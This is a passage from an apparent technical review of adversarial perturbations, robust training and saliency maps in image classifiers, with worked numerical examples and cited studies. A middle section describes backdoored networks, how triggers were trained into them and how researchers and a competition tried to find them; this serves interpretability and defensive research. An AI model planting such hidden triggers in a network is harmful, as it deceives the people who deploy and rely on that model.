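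A fault can also arise when the data contains no fragile features. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images that were almost entirely black or entirely white, with a little pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A linear classifier could solve this task and withstand very large perturbations. The ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but by the time it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image. To memorise the wrong labels, it had to learn a very irregular function, and a perturbation map of it would partly show those irregularities.

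Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. Changing a robust feature's value only for images unlike any real photograph leaves it just as useful on real photographs, but lets an attacker reverse it by moving an image slightly away from them. The definition therefore counts a network's fault as a non-robust feature if the fault is combined with a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definition allows such combinations, but argue that networks trained on perturbations of this kind would not have generalised to ordinary photographs. That is a good reply if the perturbations contain only the fault, but it doesn't rule out a mixture of faults and useful features, as the linear example showed.

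More recently, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributed adversarial examples to superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. If this is right, a map for one class should contain traces of unrelated features that share neurons with that class's features.

### Features that need labels

If non-robust features are real properties of photographs, we might expect other ways of learning from photographs to use them too. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) with a different set of images, also based on the work of Ilyas and his co-authors. They made each image by changing a randomly chosen photograph until a standard network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to a second photograph. They gave the new image the second photograph's label,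 though it still looked mostly like the first. They also made a robust version of the set with a robust network, and in those images the labelled object was visible.

The two sets are about equally useful for ordinary training with labels. Ilyas and his co-authors had reached 87.7% accuracy on CIFAR10 with the non-robust set and 85.4% with the robust one. Li and his co-authors added three methods that learn from images without labels. The first, contrastive learning, matches altered copies of the same image. The second fills in hidden patches, and the third is a diffusion model. They trained a linear classifier on the features each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on ordinary photographs.

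On CIFAR10, the lowest of these ratios across all four methods was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust images had a ratio of 0.645 in training with labels but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. Perturbations also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between different kinds of training, even for the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that help with one kind of training and are not real features of the images.

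The evidence doesn't quite support this, because the features were also faint. In a reconstruction task, missing a pattern that changes pixel values by 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the average squared error. Missing ordinary variation of 0.25 adds 0.0625, or 625 times as much. A method that learns without labels therefore gains little by learning a faint pattern, even one that predicts the class perfectly. The prominent content of these images came from the unrelated first photograph, and the linear classifier had little else to use. Repeating the test with non-robust patterns as visible as the rest of the image would show whether faintness was the reason.

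The study does establish that the usefulness of these features depends heavily on training with labels. A map from an ordinary classifier may therefore show patterns that a network trained on the same photographs by another method would not use.

### What robust training changes

Robust training changes which features of the data influence the gradient. As with the one-step attack, the worst small l-infinity perturbation raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst perturbation, so to first order it minimises

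the average of L(x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁.

Training against l∞ perturbations adds a penalty on the l1 norm of the input gradient, while training against l2 perturbations penalizes its l2 norm.

The two penalties treat overlapping evidence differently. Suppose two pixels indicate the class, with strengths of 1 and 0.8, and a linear model needs w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1. The weights with the smallest l1 norm are (1, 0), while those with the smallest l2 norm are about (0.61, 0.49). The l1 penalty sets the weight of pixel 2 to zero, although that pixel is nearly as informative as pixel 1. A blank area in the map of an l-infinity-trained network can therefore contain good evidence about the class.

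To first order, the penalty also mainly affects photographs for which the network gives the right class a low probability. With two classes and cross-entropy, the size of the loss gradient is the size of the score gradient multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right class. This factor is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.4 when p is 0.6.

Ilyas and his co-authors analysed how robust training turns the direction of the gradient. In their model, the images of two classes follow bell curves with centres at μ and −μ, and Σ contains the variance of each feature. The gradient of the best standard classifier points along Σ⁻¹μ, so it favours features with little variation. Under l2 adversarial training, each variance σ is replaced by

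σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4),

where 1/λ increases with the budget. Take μ = (1, 0.2) and variances of 1 and 0.01. The second feature differs less between the classes but is more reliable, because its variation is so small. The standard gradient points along (1, 20), 76 degrees away from μ. If 1/λ is 0.1, the variances become 1.19 and 0.14, and the new gradient is 49 degrees from μ.

The closer a gradient is to μ, the more it looks like the visible difference between average members of the two classes. Both classifiers learned from the same data, and the training method changed only how much each feature counts. The class pattern in a robust network's map can therefore come from the data, even though the training made it visible.

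Another experiment by Ilyas and his co-authors roughly shows how much the data contributes to robustness. They trained a network in the ordinary way on the robust version of CIFAR10. Its accuracy under l2 attacks with a budget of 0.5 was 21.9%, compared with 0% for a standard network and 70.9% for an adversarially trained one. Li and his co-authors got a similar 18.9% with a stronger attack. Filtering the data helped, but much less than adversarial training on the original photographs.

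### Sparsity and the training budget

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, use the l1 penalty to explain why the gradient maps of such networks often look sparse, with most values close to zero. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. It describes what happens as the training set and the layer grow, while the budget and the penalty on large weights shrink together at suitable rates. In this limit, training selects from the classifiers with the lowest possible loss one that minimises

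the average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α × (a measure of the network's complexity),

where f is the network's output and α sets the balance between the two terms. The theorem applies to a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain loss functions.

Their two-dimensional example shows why even a small perturbation budget can matter. In the middle of the data, both labels are equally likely at every point, so all boundaries there are equally accurate. Standard training produced a very irregular boundary. Training against l-infinity perturbations produced one mostly parallel to the axes, where only one entry of the gradient is nonzero, while training against l2 perturbations produced a roughly diagonal one, where both entries are nonzero.

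The theorem describes a vanishing budget and doesn't predict how sparsity changes as the budget grows. For that, Lunk and colleagues compared ResNet-18s on CIFAR10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNet, trained with different l-infinity budgets. Adversarial training lowered the l1 norm of the gradient, and the share of entries below a fixed threshold rose with the budget. This share would also rise if every entry simply shrank by the same factor, so a better measure is Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall size:

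(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1),

where d is the number of entries. It is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one differs from zero. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the l-infinity budget. Stronger weight decay (the penalty on large weights) hardly affected it, and training against l2 perturbations didn't increase it and even lowered it at larger budgets. This is good evidence that the l-infinity bound in training causes the sparsity. The gradients are only approximately sparse, though, since very few entries are exactly zero.

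Sparsity doesn't make a map readable. For networks with one hidden layer that classified images as frogs or ships, Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after standard training and 0.20 after adversarial training. Random numbers drawn from a normal distribution would score about 0.21 for an image of that size. The measure also doesn't depend on pixel position, so shuffling the pixels would leave it unchanged.

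The l1 penalty probably doesn't produce the class shapes either. The recognisable animals and objects described earlier came from networks trained against l2 perturbations, and l2 training doesn't make gradients sparser. The penalty is a better explanation for why the background is quiet.

In another example, Lunk and his co-authors computed gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. The adversarially trained networks again gave sparser and more structured maps than the standard one. Lunk and his co-authors don't say that the structure resembled a goldfish or a tennis ball, and it may have come from the bird instead. Comparing the maps for several wrong classes on the same photograph would show which parts depend on the target class.

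### Readable gradients without adversarial training

Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned when they match the parts and shapes that people consider relevant to a class. Adversarial training often produces such gradients, but Woods and his co-authors produced them with only a penalty on large input gradients. Lunk and his co-authors cite similar work by Ross and Doshi-Velez, who found that penalising the gradient directly made networks more robust and easier to interpret. They also cite Serrurier and co-authors, who got more explainable gradients by limiting how fast a network's output can change with its input and training it with a loss based on optimal transport.

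These methods never train on attacked images, so attacks during training can't be the source of the readable patterns. But they all limit how strongly the network reacts to small changes, much as adversarial training does to first order. The methods therefore support a broader version of the training account, in which reduced sensitivity makes gradients readable however training achieves it. Challenging that version would require a network with readable gradients that small perturbations still fool easily.

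Reduced sensitivity doesn't create the shapes, however. The standard network from which Park and his co-authors obtained readable perturbations must already have contained information about the shapes, and using many photographs only made it visible. This fits the idea that robust training and averaging both suppress other parts of the gradient and leave a class pattern that comes from the data.

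### Features that several classes share

The features that a robust network uses can change even within a single training run. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features that belong to more than one class, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class, they calculated how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributed to the class's score on attacked test images. They then compared these contributions between classes and took high similarity as a sign that the network used shared features.

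When a network was trained on CIFAR10 for 200 passes through the data, the similarity between classes was already noticeable after 70 passes and was higher after 108, when the network was most robust on test images. By the end, the similarity had dropped considerably. After pass 108, robustness on the training images kept improving while robustness on test images got worse, a problem known as robust overfitting.

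Wei and colleagues think the labels cause the drop in similarity. A wheel helps the network tell a car from a cat, but it also raises the score for "truck", which counts as an error when the label is "car". Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. When the researchers trained with softer labels from another network, which can give some probability to "truck", the similarity had hardly dropped by the end of training.

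Their Grad-CAM maps fit this explanation. For one car, the most robust version of the network responded to the whole vehicle, including the wheels, while the final version responded mainly to the roof. In other images, the final version responded mainly to a horse's mane and a deer's antlers. They chose images that the earlier version classified correctly under attack and the final version did not, so the examples probably show a larger difference than a random selection would.

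The study didn't include perturbation maps, but its result suggests that a map could show a car with wheels for one saved version of a network and mostly a roof for a later one. The photographs would be the same for both, so the missing wheels in the later map wouldn't mean that the data lacked wheels.

Shared features also make a map depend on the photograph where the attack starts. Under cross-entropy, the gain from a small change is its effect on the target's score minus its average effect on all scores, weighted by the current probabilities. Suppose a wheel raises the score for "car" by 2 and the score for "truck" by 1.8. Adding the wheel gives an initial gain of about 2 on a photograph that the network confidently classifies as a cat, but only about 0.2 on one that it confidently classifies as a truck. A map towards "car" could therefore contain clear wheels when the attack starts from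 the cat photograph and almost none when it starts from the truck photograph.

### An experiment to separate the sources

Testing the accounts against each other would require varying the data, the training method and the random seed separately. One could make a second version of CIFAR10 with the wheels of every car and truck painted over. On each version, one would train several networks with each of four methods (standard training, l-infinity training, l2 training and a gradient penalty), using different seeds and at least two architectures. All the maps would use the same photographs, target classes and attack settings. Every attack would start from the unchanged photograph, because random starts alone can make two maps of one network almost unrelated.

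If wheel shapes appear in the maps only when the training photographs contain wheels, the shapes come from the data. If they appear under robust training but not under standard training, the training method affects whether they are visible. A pattern that changes with every random seed is more likely to be an artifact of one network.

The similarity between maps would also give a rough estimate of how much they share. If two maps of equal length consist of a common part and unrelated individual parts, their cosine similarity equals the common part's share of the squared length. A similarity of 0.3 between maps from networks that differ only in their seeds would mean that the common part makes up 30% of each map's squared length. One could then repeat the relabelling experiment with the common part alone and with the individual part alone, at the same budget and with random targets. If the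 data account is right, a new network should learn to classify ordinary photographs from the common part but learn almost nothing from the individual part.

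## Whether the maps identify what the model relies on

A class pattern can come from the training photographs without affecting ordinary predictions. Testing whether a map shows what a network relies on requires a case where the answer is known, and researchers usually create one by building the answer into the network or the images.

Most tests of this kind have used gradients rather than perturbation maps. Their results apply exactly to a map made with a single l2 step from the original image, because that map is the gradient multiplied by a constant. How well they apply to a map made with many steps is mostly unknown.

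### A network with a planted trigger

A backdoor, or trojan, is a fault someone deliberately trains into a network. The network behaves normally unless a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image, in which case it gives an answer the attacker chose. Whoever planted the trigger therefore knows at least one thing the network responds to.

Akhtar and Jalwana trained three backdoored VGG-16 networks on ImageNet. In the illustrated example, a Nike logo made the network classify any photograph as a castle. Their input-agnostic maps for "castle" contained recognisable traces of the logo. They point out that a saliency map for a single photograph wouldn't help here, because a user who doesn't know the trigger has no photograph that contains it.

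This study bears directly on the question because it tested real perturbation maps, including the l2 projection, but it is very small. Akhtar and Jalwana give no detection rate, and they don't show castle maps from a clean network for comparison. They also knew which class to look at. A user who suspected a backdoor would have to make a map for each of the 1,000 classes, which would take about 13 days on one graphics card at the reported 19 minutes per map. All their triggers were visible patterns, and they note that modern backdoors can use invisible ones.

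The task also suits the method unusually well, because a backdoor trigger raises the target class's score on any photograph, and the input-agnostic algorithm searches for a pattern that does this. The result is good evidence that the maps can reveal such patterns. It is weaker evidence that they can reveal features a network uses only in combination, such as towers against a sky, and it doesn't show whether the network uses the castle-like shapes elsewhere in the map.

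### Asking people to find the trigger

Akhtar and Jalwana knew what to look for when they saw the logo, but Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, put the question to people who didn't. They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 by training it for two more passes through ImageNet with some images altered or relabelled. Each patch or style trigger used about one in 3,000 images, and each natural-object trigger used about one in 1,500. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

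| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A style applied to the whole photograph | Jaguar pattern gives "vizsla", a hunting dog | 82% to 100% |
| An object that is naturally in the photograph | Fork gives "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers were meant to work on only one class of photograph. For example, a green star made the model classify a photograph of a wallet as an orangutan.

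Casper and his co-authors tested nine feature-synthesis tools, which construct a picture from scratch to make the classifier produce a chosen output. Each tool made 100 pictures per trigger, and the survey used the ten that best achieved the tool's objective. Participants were split into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each trigger, participants picked from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

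No single tool helped people find the right trigger more than half of the time on average, and no tool worked for the style triggers. The best tools included two attacks that work through an image generator, which fits the view that a pixel bound is too weak a constraint. Showing people the pictures from all nine tools gave the best average result, but it wasn't significantly better, statistically, than the best single tool.

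None of the nine tools made projected perturbation maps. The closest was probably TABOR, which reconstructs a trigger while penalising its size. For the style triggers, Casper and colleagues let TABOR change the whole image, which makes its result very similar to a perturbation computed over many photographs. TABOR was among the worst tools overall. This suggests that perturbation maps may also do poorly, but the evidence is indirect because TABOR has neither the projection nor the refinement with the network's own response.

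The benchmark is probably easier than real debugging because planted triggers tend to be very strong associations, but it is also harder because people have to recognise the trigger from a strange picture. They could fail to identify it even when the map reflects the network accurately, so Casper and colleagues don't treat failure as strong evidence against a tool.

They also tested 16 saliency methods under much more favourable conditions. The photographs already contained the patch trigger, and each method only had to mark where it was. The score was the correlation between the map and the true outline of the patch, averaged over 100 photographs. The baseline was an edge detector that ignored the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in output, beat the edge detector consistently. The plain gradient beat it slightly on average.

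This score can slightly understate how well a map identifies what the network uses, because the network may have learned to respond to only part of the patch. The patch covered about 8% of the image. If the network used only a quarter of it, a map that marked exactly that quarter would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the whole patch. The same limit applies to an edge detector, however, so the comparison with it still counts against the saliency methods.

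A follow-up competition set a new record on the survey. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) also asked entrants to identify four secret triggers in the same network, using any method. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. Entrants still could not identify style triggers.

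Both entries that found every secret trigger compared the compromised network with a clean one. Nicolson measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of named concepts and looked for the largest differences. Yun and co-authors generated patches and checked which classes the compromised network confused more than a clean one did.

Tagade and Rumbelow, who found three of the four, had a problem that probably affects perturbation maps too. They generated an image of each class by changing pixels directly, with few assumptions about how the image should look. When they simply maximised the class's output, the strong natural features of the class tended to hide subtler ones such as the trigger. Changing the objective reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Targeted PGD also maximises the output for a class, so a feature missing from a perturbation map may just be weaker than the ones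 that appear.

An analyst could compute the same map for a compromised network and its clean original, using the same photographs and settings, and subtract what the two maps have in common. This requires a clean original, which often exists when the compromised network was fine-tuned from a public one.

### A part of the image that doesn't matter

Planting a trigger gives researchers a feature that they know the network uses. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) instead gave networks a feature that didn't help them classify the images.

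Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other always contains the same figure, a square with diagonal lines, so it carries no information about the class. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Every network reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the uninformative block changed almost no predictions.

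The gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and his co-authors found the same contrast with a small fully connected network and a ResNet-18. They suspected that the standard gradients were marking every place where a digit might appear in some image, and called this feature leakage. To check, they made a version of the data in which the digit was always at the top, and the standard networks' gradients then highlighted only the top block.

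A small example shows how leakage arises. Suppose one of an image's five positions contains a signal of +1 or −1 and the others are 0. A network can classify the image by adding the five values. The gradient of this sum is 1 at every position, so an attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 changes all five by the same amount, and the map does not show where the signal was. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their experiment with ten positions, only five of which could contain the signal, a standard network gave those five equal weight and the rest none.

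The simple sum isn't robust. With a budget of 0.35, an attacker can lower each of the five values by 0.35 and bring a score of +1 down to −0.75. A network could resist this by ignoring the first 0.35 of every value, positive or negative, and adding up only the excess. The original image then scores 0.65, and the attack can reduce that only to 0.30, so the answer stays right. The gradient is now zero at the four empty positions, because small changes there have no effect. Shah and colleagues found that a network trained robustly at this budget did highlight only the signal. They leave open how adversarial training achieves this, but the example shows one way it could.

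The protection can partly fail if the map uses a larger budget than the training did. With a budget of 0.5, an attack on this thresholded network would still not change the empty positions if it started from the original image, but from a random start it would turn about 15% of them into evidence for the wrong class.

Whether leakage is an error depends on what the analyst wants to know. Adding the strokes of a digit to the uninformative block might change a standard network's prediction, so a perturbation map that marks this block can correctly show what would alter the prediction. But it is wrong as an explanation of the original prediction, which would have been the same with the block blank. The horse's legs in the sandwich photograph were ambiguous in the same way.

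Shah and colleagues tested only gradients. They also used an uninformative block rather than a misleading one, so they could not find out whether a robust network relies more on an object than on a misleading clue beside it.

### Simulated brain scans

Researchers who use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through blood flow, want to know which activity a prediction depends on, but they don't know the right answer either. In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) first used artificial scans. Each scan was a 32 by 32 pixel grid with small active squares and random noise, and belonged to class A, B or C. Some squares were active in only one class, some in two, and some in all three.

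A good map for class A should reflect how informative each square is. McClure and colleagues took the noise-free pattern for A and subtracted the average of the three patterns, which gives these values:

| Squares active in | Value in the correct map for A |
|---|---|
| A only | +0.67 |
| A and B, or A and C | +0.33 |
| A, B and C | 0 |
| B only, or C only | −0.33 |
| B and C | −0.67 |

The score was the correlation between this map and the network's gradient map. Another score compared the gradient towards B, calculated on a scan from A, with the difference between the two patterns. This second comparison is very close to a test of whether a targeted perturbation map is correct.

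Every model McClure and colleagues tested classified the artificial scans perfectly, but the quality of their maps varied widely. Adversarial training generally improved the maps of both linear and nonlinear networks. A simple model that compares each scan with the average scan of each class had the best maps for the correct class when the squares were always in the same place. It did worse when the squares' positions varied slightly between simulated people.

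They repeated the comparison on real scans from 965 people doing seven kinds of task, such as gambling or listening to a story. They approximated the correct map for each person as that person's activity during the task minus their average activity over all tasks. An adversarially trained network had the best maps on both scores, and its accuracy of 98.07% was not significantly different from the standard version's 98.39%. Robust training reduced accuracy much less here than on ImageNet.

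Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input. When used to show what would turn a language scan into a movement scan, it removed existing activity but failed to add any around the central sulcus, a groove next to the area that controls movement. Multiplying by the input can't give much weight to places where activity is absent, but a targeted perturbation can add activity there.

The scores measure agreement with the information in the data, which may differ from what a model uses. With the noise that McClure and colleagues used, a model that looks only at the squares specific to one class and picks the most active of the three would make about two errors in 100,000 scans. A perfectly accurate map of this model would correlate at only 0.71 with the correct map for A, because it would leave out the shared squares. A high score is still informative, since a map that doesn't reflect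 the model is unlikely to match the data so well. A lower score could mean either that the map is bad or that the model ignores some of the evidence.

### Randomising the network

For ordinary photographs and networks, there is usually no known correct map to compare with. The model randomisation test therefore checks only whether the map depends on the trained weights. The experimenter replaces those weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

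Several popular methods fail the randomisation test. McClure and colleagues cite Adebayo and co-authors, who found that integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and two versions of guided backpropagation gave similar maps before and after randomisation. Their maps depend too much on the photograph. The plain gradient passes the test, even though its maps look worse to most people.

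A perturbation map can easily pass the randomisation test, though. Random weights give an almost unrelated pattern of gradient signs, so even a saturated map of pure noise would change completely and pass. The test is more useful for finding the parts of a map that stay the same. If the outline of a bright sky remains after randomisation, it probably comes from pixels that had reached the limit of their valid range. A compact blob that remains may come from a refinement mask.

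### Deleting pixels and training again

Pan and colleagues scored AGI partly by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the output fell. Deletion tests like this produce images unlike anything in the training data. A photograph full of black specks has thousands of sharp edges that no camera would produce, and the network's response to it is weak evidence of how it handles a normal picture. Suppose deleting the top tenth of the pixels lowers the probability of the right class from 0.90 to 0.30, but deleting a random tenth lowers it to 0.40. Most of the drop then comes from the damage rather than the loss of important pixels. AXAI's re-attack test avoided this damage but was circular.

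Hooker and co-authors proposed deleting the pixels from all the training and test images and training a new network on what remains. The new network's training images contain black specks, so the specks are no longer unfamiliar input. According to Shah and colleagues, several methods, including the plain gradient, did no better than a random ranking on this test. The gradient therefore passes the randomisation test but fails this one, which is possible because a map can depend on the weights without ranking the pixels usefully.

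Shah and colleagues adapted the test to compare the two ends of a ranking:

score at k = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%.

Both accuracies come from newly trained networks. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a useful one scores above zero. On CIFAR10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the gradients of standard ResNets scored below zero for k below 40. The pixels with the largest gradients were therefore less useful for recognising the class than those with the smallest. The gradients of robust networks scored above zero, and the score rose with the budget used in training.

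This result is strong evidence against reading the strongest pixels of a standard network's gradient as the important ones. It doesn't quite prove that the ranking misdescribes the original network, because a new network may learn to use whatever pixels it gets. If a standard network relies on faint, scattered patterns, the pixels that matter to it may be nearly useless on their own for training a new network. The shape of the deleted area may also reveal the class. A ranking that traces the outline of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole or island, and the new network could learn from that shape.

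Robust networks did better on both this test and the known-block test, and worked examples like the thresholded sum suggest why. But both tests measure how well a gradient ranks the pixels, and they don't show whether the network relies on good evidence.

### Robust networks with the wrong evidence

In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a robust network can still rely on background or other irrelevant features, and that its maps can be stable even when they highlight those features. They add a term to adversarial training that pushes the network's Grad-CAM heat map towards a reference map of the regions that ought to matter.

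One of their datasets contains photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras at fixed locations, so a classifier could easily learn to rely on the unchanging background. These are the results for one location. The last column shows how many percentage points the class probability fell when they removed the area that Grad-CAM highlighted.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Fall after removal |
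|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.6% | 43.4 |
| Adversarial, without the reference map | 42.8% | 37.7 |
| Adversarial, with the reference map | 42.4% | 58.4 |

The two adversarially trained networks were almost equally robust, but removing the highlighted area affected them very differently. Robustness evidently doesn't determine how much a network depends on the area its heat map marks. Without the reference map, adversarial training even gave a lower figure than standard training.

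It is less clear that the network without the reference map used the wrong features. A small fall in probability means that the network could classify the image without the highlighted area, perhaps because it used the background or because Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong part of the animal. The opposite test, which kept only the highlighted area, also favours the standard network. Its probability fell by 15.0 points, compared with 52.1 for the network with guided training. Both tests have the problems already described with deleting parts of an image, and Chen and colleagues didn't examine perturbation maps.

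Their general argument is sound for another reason. Adversarial training discourages reliance on faint features, but a misleading feature need not be faint. Suppose blue water fills half of a shark photograph and changes each pixel value there by 0.3 from what it would be on land. Erasing that difference takes an l2 change of about 82. If the fin covers 500 pixels and differs from the water by 0.5 in every colour channel, erasing it takes an l2 change of about 19. Because an attacker can remove the fin more easily, adversarial training encourages reliance on the water instead.

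This fits the water and the diving cage that robust networks produced for "white shark". In such cases, a clear map of the background may be faithful, and the fault is the network's reliance on that background.

BlockMNIST would be good for a controlled study of this. One could put a large grey square in the second block of 95% of the images of a 1 and 5% of the images of a 0, which would make the square a highly robust but imperfect clue. One could then swap the squares to measure how much each network relied on them, and compare the result with the network's perturbation maps.

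### What people see in the perturbations

Most papers print the class name next to the picture, which helps readers see the class in it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested people without telling them which class each perturbation was meant to produce. They changed photographs with l2-bounded perturbations generated from a standard ResNet-50 and three robust ones. Participants saw each changed image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

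The largest budget was 30, or about 0.077 per pixel value if spread evenly, close to the size of the changes in the sandwich explanations. These are the results for a network trained against l2 perturbations of up to 3:

| Goal of the perturbation | What people did |
|---|---|
| Move away from the original category | About 90% of answers no longer matched it |
| Move towards a chosen category | 60% of answers matched the chosen one (guessing gives 11%) |

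Perturbations of the same size from the standard network hardly affected people, and neither did partly blending the photograph with a real one from the chosen category. The robust network's changes were therefore unusually effective for their size. The targeted changes also worked on photographs from the internet and social media (55%) and on images of random noise (70%), although some categories often looked unconvincing in the noise images.

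The results of Gaziv and colleagues are the best evidence that people can recognise the content of robust networks' perturbations without being told what to look for. However, the study used whole changed images and broad animal groups, so it is weaker evidence that people can recognise a perturbation displayed on its own or tell one breed of dog from another. To be misled equally often, people also needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did. The network evidently reacts to something in the smaller perturbations that people miss or discount.

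That gap is one reason why success with people doesn't establish faithfulness. If a perturbation adds both a dog's ears and a faint texture, people would respond to the ears, but the network might respond mainly to the texture. Casper and his co-authors make the same point about synthetic features in general, which may affect a network through the parts that people recognise or through hidden patterns. One way to find out which one the network relies on is to show it each part separately, as Park and colleagues did with their patches.

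An image can also be useful to people for reasons unrelated to the network. If a perturbation exaggerated the wing bars of a rare bird, it might help students learn to identify the species. An artist who had never used the network could help them just as much by drawing the same wing bars. The students' progress would show that wing bars are a good clue to the species, but not whether the network uses them.

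The trigger surveys avoid this problem because the right answer is a fact about the network. Nobody could guess from general knowledge that a fork makes this network classify an image as a cicada, so people who choose the fork more often than chance must have got the information from the pictures. But even in these surveys, a failure to choose correctly would not show that the pictures are inaccurate. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, the standard network's perturbations meant almost nothing to the participants, yet they accurately recorded what changed that network's output.
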